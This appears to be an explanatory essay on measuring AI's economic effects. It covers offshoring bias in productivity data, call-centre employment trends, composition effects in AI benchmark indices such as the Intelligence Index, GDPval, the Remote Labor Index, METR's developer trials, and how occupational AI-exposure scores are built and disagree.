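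Losing a job to someone in Manila can hurt a worker in Ohio as much as losing it to software. But economic disempowerment in the broad sense depends on whether firms still need people, and a bank that moves jobs abroad needs as many people as before.

### When the least productive work leaves

Suppose a software firm's staff work 60 hours on product development, which produces $100 an hour, and 40 hours on customer support, which produces $40 an hour. The firm then hires a contractor abroad to do the support for $1,000.

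| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked at home | 100 | 60 |
| Sales | $7,600 | $7,600 |
| Payment to the contractor | $0 | $1,000 |
| Value added at home | $7,600 | $6,600 |
| Value added per hour | $76 | $110 |

Domestic output per hour rises by $34, or 45%, though nobody works better. Of that increase, $24 is a composition effect, because only the $100-an-hour work remains. The other $10 comes from the contractor charging $1,000 for support worth $1,600 at American prices. The $600 saved, spread over 60 hours, adds $10 per hour.

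The labour share falls too. If the firm pays its staff 60% of what they produce, they receive $4,560 of $7,600 before the move and $3,600 of $6,600 after it, or 54.5%. Offshoring can therefore produce the same faster productivity growth and lower labour share that the displacement reading attributes to AI. If the firm had paid the $1,000 to an AI company instead, its accounts would show the same figures.

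### Offshoring bias

The $10 should disappear when statisticians adjust for prices, because the firm still uses $1,600 worth of support but pays less for it. But statisticians often miss such savings, and *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (Houseman, Kurz and colleagues, 2011) explains why.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the price of a specific item from a specific firm, with separate surveys for domestic producers and importers. Suppose a manufacturer stops buying a part from an American supplier for $100 and buys it from a Chinese one for $60. The American supplier still charges $100, so the domestic index doesn't change. The import index doesn't change either, because the Bureau has no earlier price for the new item. Statisticians then see spending on parts fall by 40% at apparently steady prices and infer that the manufacturer is making the same goods with 40% fewer parts,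 which looks like a gain in efficiency.

The size of the error depends on how much business the cheaper supplier wins. If i is the measured rise in prices, Δs the increase in the cheaper supplier's share of purchases and d its discount, then

overstatement of price growth = (1 + i) × Δs × d

For farm, construction and mining machinery in 2006, the measured price rise was 3.5%, the share from developing countries grew by almost 3.5 percentage points, and the discount was roughly 40%. The overstatement was 1.035 × 0.035 × 0.4, or about 1.4 points, so the true price rise was about 2.1%.

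Between 1997 and 2007, imports rose from 17% to 25% of the materials that US manufacturers used. Manufacturing lost a fifth of its jobs, yet its official value added grew by 3% a year after inflation. Houseman and colleagues estimate that offshoring bias inflated that growth by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year, and the growth of multifactor (or total factor) productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Outside computers and electronics, the bias may account for a fifth to a half of the growth in value added.

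The range is wide mainly because the discount is uncertain. The economists couldn't observe American firms switching from domestic to foreign suppliers, so they compared import prices from rich and poor countries. Goods from developing countries were 63% cheaper on average, but only about 25% cheaper after an adjustment for quality.

Imported parts also inflated measured labour productivity in manufacturing. The Bureau's measure of manufacturing output left out parts that one American factory sold to another, but included the value of imported parts. When a carmaker switched from American to imported wheels, the hours of the American wheel makers dropped out of the calculation while the value of the finished cars stayed in, so output per hour rose automatically. Lucy Eldridge and Michael Harper found that imported materials explained 20% of the growth in manufacturing labour productivity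 from 1997 to 2006.

These estimates cover goods, whereas the work most exposed to AI is in services such as support, accounting and programming. The same error can occur in services, but it would have to be enormous to explain the recent acceleration in US productivity, which Syverson puts at 0.7 percentage points a year. If the work costs 40% less abroad, firms would have to move an additional 1.75% of business output there every year. They would pay roughly $250 billion for it, about six times the 2025 revenue of the entire Philippine outsourcing industry. The composition effect would add to the price error, so offshoring could still explain a small part of the acceleration.

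### AI as a cause of offshoring

AI can itself make work easier to move abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may be having a similar effect on labour, because firms can trade it across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

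AI may also narrow differences in skill. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times, cites a study in which AI assistance let support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. If a new agent in Cebu can perform almost as well as a veteran in Ohio, the lower wage in Cebu becomes more attractive to employers.

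Offshoring is a confounder if firms that use AI heavily would have moved work abroad anyway, for instance to save on wages. If AI made the move practical, offshoring is a mediator, and comparing only firms that offshore equally would leave out part of AI's effect on American workers. Many firms probably moved work for both reasons, in which case no single adjustment is right.

AI can also replace work that has already moved abroad. Contractors often handle scripted, repetitive tasks, which are among the easiest to automate, and a client can drop a contractor without laying off any of its own staff. The first job losses might then occur in Manila or Bangalore and would not appear in American data.

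### Call centres

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

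If firms in rich countries had only moved calls abroad, call centres in poorer countries should have gained roughly as many jobs as those in rich countries lost. The fall in the global total suggests that firms need fewer call-centre workers overall. The contrast with other office jobs makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers solving problems through ordinary apps and websites.

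The number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen 3.7% since 2023, from 2,859,000 to 2,753,000, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. In the Philippines, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million.

These totals can't show that American jobs moved to the Philippines. Philippine contractors also serve clients in other countries, and the Philippine category includes work other than answering calls. The Philippine gain is consistent with the global decline, since one country can win a larger share of a shrinking industry. The two figures also come from different kinds of sources. Revelio Labs builds its estimates largely from online professional profiles, while the Philippine count comes from an industry association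 (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*).

Growth in the Philippines is also slowing. The country's whole outsourcing industry employed 1.9 million people in 2025, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 9.2% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Employment growth | 8.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

Ammachchi attributes the gap between revenue and jobs partly to automation. But the gap was smaller in 2025 than in 2023, and it grows beyond its earlier size only in the forecast for 2026. The revenue figures are also not adjusted for inflation, so revenue can grow faster than employment even if each worker handles no more calls.

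In July 2026 the industry's main association cut its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end is 50,000 jobs below the 2025 level. The Straits Times points out that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic target. A US bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, and rules under consideration at the Federal Communications Commission could also reduce hiring. If clients delay expanding in the Philippines because of these proposals, job growth there will slow for reasons unrelated to automation.

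Headcounts may also miss some losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally ending their employment. Workers have accused the contractor TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people, and about 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were on floating status in late 2025. These two cases add up to about 0.1% of the 1.68 million, so the practice would have to be far more common to cancel out the reported growth.

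The evidence on back-office work is also mixed. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace outsourced tasks in both countries. Yet Omega Healthcare plans to double its Philippine workforce to 5,000 this year, and multinationals have created more than 20,000 jobs in their own offices there, known as global capability centres. When an American company hires junior accountants or programmers through such an office, its US payroll may show only that it has stopped hiring juniors.

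### The outsourcing check in the Stanford study

The possibility that work moved abroad matters for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of ADP payrolls that covers only workers in the United States. The study uses remote work as a proxy to check whether outsourcing explains the weak employment of young workers in exposed occupations, since on-site jobs are hard to send overseas.

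One study divided occupations by whether people can do them from home. Young workers in occupations more exposed to AI did worse in both groups, which suggests that outsourcing isn't the only cause. The study then compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding two measures of remote work fixed, one at a time.

| Held fixed | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
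| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |

The gap should have shrunk much more if it came mainly from employers sending remote-capable jobs abroad. However, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using data from online profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the ADP data allowed, and exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think differences between the datasets explain the disagreement.

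Remote work is only a rough proxy for offshoring. Bookkeeping and filing clerks are exposed and count as on-site, yet firms have sent bookkeeping abroad for years. The less exposed remote jobs include lawyers and family therapists, who usually need a local licence. If firms offshored bookkeeping and programming but not law or therapy, exposed occupations would lose jobs in both the remote and on-site groups, and the check would wrongly rule out offshoring as the cause. Few on-site jobs are highly exposed, so the researchers also had to merge the top two exposure groups for that comparison.

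The age pattern is probably stronger evidence against offshoring. A firm that moved a whole department abroad would also cut experienced staff, and the study finds no comparable gap among them. But a firm might send only its junior work overseas. The study also finds the losses concentrated in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks rather than to help with them, which it treats as a sign that AI is responsible. But tasks that a chatbot can complete from brief instructions may be equally easy to hand to a contractor abroad, so offshoring could produce the same pattern.

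### Data that would separate the causes

ADP removes employers' identities from the data, so the Stanford researchers can't check whether a firm that stopped hiring juniors in Chicago was hiring them in Bangalore. Matched records of each firm's staff in every country, by occupation and age, would show this for direct employees. Data on trade in services would help track work sent to outside contractors, because services that American firms buy from abroad count as US imports.

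| Cause | Jobs at home | Jobs abroad | Imported services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms seek cheaper labour | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| AI replaces work at home | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| AI replaces work already abroad | Little change | Fall | Fall |
| AI makes work easier to move | Fall | Rise | Rise, mostly at firms that adopt AI |

Researchers would also need to know when each firm began using AI and for which tasks, because only the timing of adoption distinguishes the first cause from the last. Trade figures are also in dollars, so if AI halves the price of an imported service, spending on it can fall while the amount of work done abroad stays the same.

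Contractors make the records harder to match. TTEC is based in Texas and runs call centres in the Philippines. In a complaint to the Philippine labour department, former TTEC employees said they had lost their jobs because the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. Verizon's staff records wouldn't include those jobs, and its payments to TTEC may have counted as purchases from another American company. Even matched records for both companies might not show whether Verizon had replaced the agents with a chatbot, hired a cheaper contractor or brought the calls back to the United States. Researchers would have to find out how the calls were handled after the contract ended.

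## Average scores on AI benchmarks and in trials

Whether a chatbot could have taken over Verizon's calls depends partly on what AI can do. Most published evidence of AI's abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so changing the mix of tasks can change the score, just as an ageing population can change the employment rate. Unlike the share of adults over 55, however, the share of coding tasks in a benchmark is chosen by the people who build it.

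### How an index combines tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index is a weighted average of test scores, just as an overall employment rate is a weighted average of the rates for different groups. If the company changes the weights from w to w′, the index of a model with scores x changes by Σ (w′ − w) × x, even if all the model's answers stay the same. The formula also covers adding a test, which raises its weight from zero, and dropping one, which lowers its weight to zero.

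Even on a single test, the average score depends on the mix of questions. HLE-Diamond is a 1,000-question exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both got 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% on knowledge. Their averages are therefore 68% and 64%. Claude's four-point lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions and would double if the exam had only knowledge questions.

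The tests also need a common scale. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, rates models by their results against each other, using the Elo system from chess. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so the top rating of 1812 counts as 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to that model's index. Dividing by 1,500 instead would make the same rating add 13.1 points.

A benchmark's average score can depend heavily on its grading rule. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks on long documents, with 1,275 criteria in all, or about 13 per task. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task, and the best model scores 33%. A model that met 92% of the criteria, with its failures scattered at random, would get roughly that score, so the same answers could be reported as 92% or 33%.

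### A better model with a lower average

Suppose a company lets its engineers choose between two AI models, and they give the harder tasks to the one they trust more.

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
| Model B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Model A's pooled score is 27 points lower than model B's, but if both had attempted equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A would have scored 67.5% and B 60%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Benchmarks avoid it by giving every model the same tasks, but in records of everyday use, different models handle different tasks.

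Difficulty is a confounder in this example, because the engineers' choice of tasks affects the score. Over a longer period it can be a mediator, because people give better models harder work. A firm's completion rate can therefore stay at 70% for two years while AI takes on far more of the firm's work. Holding difficulty fixed would hide that change.

### Revisions of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index in 2026. It drops tests on which most leading models score near the top, because those tests no longer distinguish between models, and adds harder ones. Scores therefore tend to fall at each major revision. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 in May, according to LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the rankings. In July the same model scored 56, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight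 days* (2026), because a new version of the index had come into use in June.

The table shows the leading model at four points in the year. The January figure comes from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* and the August one from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| 2026 | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| May | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
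| August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

Treating these scores as one series makes progress appear to slow in summer and reverse in autumn. Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped to 56 on the new scale by July, so Claude Opus 5 was about seven points ahead of it, not two. The true lead was slightly smaller because corrected grading raised scores a little in August. Scores from the two versions can be linked in this way if at least one model is measured under both. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps old and new totals in separate fields for that purpose, and in October Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale.

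A revision can also change the gap between models. The October version widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet published the weights. Two new tests, each weighted at 15%, account for more than half of the 12 points. On scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59%, which adds 3.75 points to the gap. On coding, Claude scored 46% and no open-weight model scored more than 28%, which adds at least 2.7 points.

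The company also removed 30 of the 70 questions in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Claude scored 61% and Kimi 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both models solved all 30 removed questions, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of nine points.

The old gap may still have been wrong. Tests with private questions now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to raise a score by training on leaked questions. If some had done so before, the old gap was too small. But the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and the science test, and neither keeps its questions private, so leaks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

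### Opposing results under a rising average

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher on hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, even though Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it solved 81% of the company's tests of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. A version trained with the material solved 90.5%, so the removal made the gain smaller but did not make hacking ability fall while other abilities improved.

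Even that effect is uncertain. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. The three scores, and the 85.7% that Moonshot gives for a rival model, all correspond to whole numbers out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance.

Kimi K3's average score hid a weakness in hacking. In July it came third on the Intelligence Index with 57, within three points of the leader. Around the same time, British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models on hacking. Those models averaged 76.2% on the testers' exploit development test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's successor then scored 46 on a revised version of the index. Comparing only the two index scores would suggest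 that Moonshot had released a worse model, although Kimi's launch post reports gains in every domain.

Models have improved much less at judging research than their general scores have risen. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and tests whether a model can pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. Guessing would give 50%, while the researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and every other leading model scored within the range that chance would produce, including Claude Opus 5, which led the Intelligence Index in August.

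Meanwhile, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, rose from 0.5% at its launch to 99.9%, according to R&D World. OpenAI's model got the higher score with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, so more than the model had changed. An index that weighted ARC-AGI-3 and TASTE equally could have risen by about 50 points with no progress on TASTE.

TASTE is too small to show that newer models are getting worse. Someone guessing on its 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so a modest gain or loss could be due to chance. The sample is large enough to show that most models score well below the human figure of 77%. That figure also depends on which judgments are included, and the benchmark includes only those researchers were strongly confident in. A reader of *TASTE can AI models judge AI safety research proposals* objected that the researchers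 had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 could not search the web. More time might raise both scores.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

People who hold the displacement reading can cite GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks that OpenAI released in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a set of slides, come from 44 occupations. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model did at least as well as the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

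People who hold the continuity reading can cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Its automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators rate the AI's work as at least equal to a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*).

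| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, 3D models, video, audio, software |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | More than 25 hours |
| Best score at launch | 48% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83% (March 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

Both scores measure the share of tasks on which AI at least matches a professional, so the large gap between them comes mainly from differences in the tasks. A GDPval task provides the necessary files and requires one piece of work. A freelance project is longer and often requires several files that fit together, in formats that AI handles less well. GDPval's own average also depends on its mix of tasks, since early models did well on clerical and sales tasks and badly on audio and video.

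The mix of tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index doesn't represent the economy. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, whether the occupation employs a hundred thousand people or several million. Its open set, which outside testers use, has 220 tasks, or five per occupation, so one task can move an occupation's score by 20 points. The Remote Labor Index contains only work that clients buy from freelancers online, and it counts a cheap project the same as an expensive one. The average project price is about $600. If the projects that AI completed averaged half that price, AI would have earned only 8% of the total value of the projects.

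Scores on the Remote Labor Index are also changing fast. In mid-2026, the best score was still 4.17%, or 10 of 240 projects, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Claude Fable 5 then completed about 39 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports scores of 8.3% and 6.3% for two other new models. The testers had also improved the software that lets the models use tools and work through a project, according to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so better models account for only part of the rise. This distinction matters much less to a client, who can use both the new models and the improved software, than to someone measuring progress in the models.

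### Failed tasks and fewer hires

A firm may still need the worker even when AI's average score is high, because one mistake can make a whole project unusable. Sehwag, a researcher who worked on the Remote Labor Index, is quoted in HCAMag giving the example of a window design that looks beautiful but that no client will pay for because the dimensions are wrong. Small failure rates add up when every step has to be right. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 60% of projects without an error.

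Suppose claims assessors at an insurer work 40 hours a week, and AI can do the tasks that fill 32 of them. The other eight hours go on interviewing claimants and deciding disputed cases. If checking the AI's work takes another eight hours, each former job leaves 16 hours of work. An insurer with one assessor still needs her. An insurer with ten has 160 hours of work left, enough for four people, and can leave the next six vacancies unfilled. AI has not taken over any assessor's whole job, but the larger insurer needs six fewer assessors. (If lower costs bring in more customers, it will need some of them back.)

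The result depends on whether staff can tell where the AI fails. If errors are unpredictable and checking takes 24 hours instead of eight, each job leaves 32 hours of work and the insurer needs eight people. Two models with the same average score can therefore have very different effects on hiring.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI, although no AI system had yet completed more than about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark. One explanation is that clients used AI for parts of a project, or for jobs much simpler than those in the benchmark. But the Upwork contracts and the benchmark cover different mixes of work, and demand may have fallen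 for other reasons.

Education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of which freelancers clients hired, while hourly rates became a better one. A freelancer could therefore lose bargaining power while still finding work. By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Freelancers who win those projects benefit, but the higher average may be partly a composition effect if clients now use chatbots to do the small jobs themselves.

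### METR's developer trials

Unlike benchmarks, trials of people working with AI measure how much time it saves them. The best known are by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In its first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

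The 19% slowdown in METR's trial was an average for programmers who knew their code so well that they had little to gain from an assistant. They worked on large projects with strict standards and used tools from early 2025. Sceptics of AI often cited the figure as a general finding about programmers, but a trial with newcomers to a project, or with small programs written from scratch, could have found a speedup without contradicting METR's.

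METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The overall average therefore depended on how many of each group METR had recruited. Comparing the returning programmers with their own earlier results holds the people roughly fixed and suggests a large improvement, although both their tasks and their tools had changed.

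METR considered the new estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for half of them by 40% and adds 10% to the rest. The average saving is 15%. If she holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving drops to about 7%, although AI's effect on each task is unchanged.

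The more programmers rely on AI, the less willing they will be to enter the tasks that suit it best into a trial where they may have to work without it. Such a trial can therefore understate the gains from AI most when they are largest. Random assignment can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial. METR changed the design of its experiments in response.

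## Measuring which tasks AI can do and which it does

A benchmark or trial covers at most a few thousand tasks, but economists who study AI's effect on employment need a number for every occupation, so they use exposure scores. They build a score by listing an occupation's tasks, rating each one and averaging the ratings. The ratings can be judgements of what AI could do or counts of what people already do with it.

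### From tasks to a score

Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations and built its best-known score, β, in four steps.

1. Take an occupation's tasks from O\*NET, which marks each one as core or supplemental.
2. Rate each task E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, E2 if that would need extra software built around the model, and E0 otherwise.
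3. Give each E1 task one point, each E2 task half a point and each E0 task nothing.
4. Average the points, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

If w is a task's weight and the weights add up to one, then

β = Σ w × (E1 + 0.5 × E2)

where E1 and E2 equal 1 for tasks with that rating and 0 for all others. The table applies the formula to an invented occupation, a rental agent with six tasks.

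| Task | Type | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write property listings | Core | E1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Check applicants against credit records | Core | E2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Show flats | Core | E0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Inspect flats for damage | Core | E0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Answer tenants' emails | Supplemental | E1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Schedule repairs | Supplemental | E2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Score (β) | | | 1.0 | 0.45 |

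A score of 0.45 doesn't mean that AI can do 45% of the job. If the weights matched the agent's working hours and AI exactly halved the time for all four exposed tasks, she would save 30% of her hours. With a chatbot alone she would save 15%.

The weights matter because O\*NET's core tasks take different amounts of time. If the agent spends 60% of her time showing and inspecting flats, and divides the rest in the same proportions as in the table, her score drops to 0.30. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their weights produce some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

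The half point for E2 matters even more. The agent's score is 0.30 if E2 tasks earn nothing and 0.60 if they earn a full point. On the human ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, with all tasks weighted equally, 2.3% of occupations score at least 0.50 if E2 tasks earn nothing, 21.6% if they earn half a point and 47.3% if they earn a full point. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call the credit for E2 a choice "that no data can settle", because it depends on how much unbuilt software should count today. They had seven newer AI models rate the tasks again and adjusted the results to match observed use of Anthropic's Claude. This gave fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if E2 tasks earn half a point, but more if they earn nothing.

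The ratings are partly guesswork. Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate tasks separately, and the two agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. But people put about 15% of tasks in that class and GPT-4 about 14%, so they would agree 75% of the time if both chose at random at those rates. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22, though it was 0.59 for β. The human raters knew chatbots well but often didn't know the occupations.

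### Observed use

The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people do with Claude. A classifier matches each sampled conversation to the O\*NET task it most resembles. Anthropic also sorts conversations into automated use and augmentation. In automated use, a person hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"). In augmentation, the person works on the task with Claude over several steps, asks it to check something or tries to learn from it.

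In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API as automated, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. Companies use the API to connect Claude to their own software, and often no one reads each reply.

"Automated" describes a conversation, though, not a job. A translator who hands a document to Claude may spend the rest of the day negotiating with clients. One session can also combine both kinds of use. Anthropic reports that in coding sessions where Claude works largely on its own, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it.

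Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined the two approaches in a measure called observed exposure (2026). A task scores zero unless Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and Claude's traffic contains at least 100 work-related uses of it. Other tasks score from 0.5, if all the use is assistive, to 1, if all of it is automated. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by estimated working time.

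Suppose rental agents use Claude to help write listings and to answer emails automatically, and suppose the weights in the table match their working hours. Their observed exposure is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20, less than half of β.

The gap is large in real occupations too. In computing and mathematical work, β is 94% but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of American workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure.

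A score of zero is hard to interpret. Eloundou and colleagues gave the top rating to authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it. The law may prevent it, or pharmacies may use other software. A task rated E0 always scores zero, so the measure misses some kinds of progress. If AI began leading virtual tours of flats, the rental agent's score would stay at 0.20. Only 3% of Claude's use falls on E0 tasks so far, but the ratings date from early 2023 and this problem will grow as AI improves.

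### A changing mix of users

All of this comes from one company's customers, who differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of conversations.

The mix of users also changes between releases. Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on holiday and more casual users had signed up. Over the same period, the average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. This was largely a composition effect, because coding work had moved to the API and simple questions about sport and weather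 had replaced it. The fall doesn't mean that programmers were using Claude for easier work.

Autonomy also varies by product. On a five-point scale, Claude's autonomy is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programming and other long tasks, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. Anthropic (2026) attributes about two thirds of the difference to people delegating more of the same tasks and one third to a different mix of outputs. Average autonomy can therefore rise when users switch to Claude Code, even if nobody changes how they use either product.

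Yin and Ogut found that 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between the releases of December 2024 and February 2026. Most moved by only one quarter, and the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.85. Researchers who compare releases can't assume that an occupation moved up because AI became more useful for it.

### Different jobs with the same score

Suppose two occupations each have ten equally long tasks. In one, AI assists with all ten. In the other, it fully automates five and nobody uses it for the rest. Both have an observed exposure of 0.5. If assistance saves 20% of the time, an employer needs 80 hours of work in the first occupation for every 100 it needed before, but only 50 in the second.

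Economists disagree about which pattern is worse for workers. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use an "O-ring" model, in which every task has to go well for the product to be worth anything. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, employment may fall only once AI has reached all the tasks, because until then workers can put the time they save into the tasks that still limit quality. Menaka Hampole and co-authors also argue that higher average exposure lowers demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks can offset this. By both accounts, the occupation with five untouched tasks is safer, even though AI saves more hours there. An average score can't distinguish the two occupations, and Massenkoff and McCrory use it mainly for simplicity.

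A job title can also cover people who do different tasks. Suppose junior developers spend 80% of their time on work AI can do and senior developers spend 30%. With equal numbers of each, the average is 55%, and any study that scores the occupation as a whole assigns that figure to both groups. If a firm then halves its junior staff, its average falls to 47%, even though AI's capabilities haven't changed.

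There is some evidence that AI can do a smaller share of experienced workers' jobs than of newcomers'. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Many said that AI lacked judgement and knowledge of their situation. The sample is far from representative (only 12% were women, for instance), and experienced people may overrate their judgement. Standard exposure scores rely on O\*NET, which has one task list per occupation, so they can't reflect any such difference between workers in the same occupation, however large.

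### How far measures agree

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine AI models rate the same British jobs with the same instructions. The share of jobs rated as highly exposed ranged from less than 0.1% to 38% across the models, but they agreed much more closely on how the jobs ranked by exposure. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than newer models did. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* concludes that exposure scores are "not measurements; they are conjecture".

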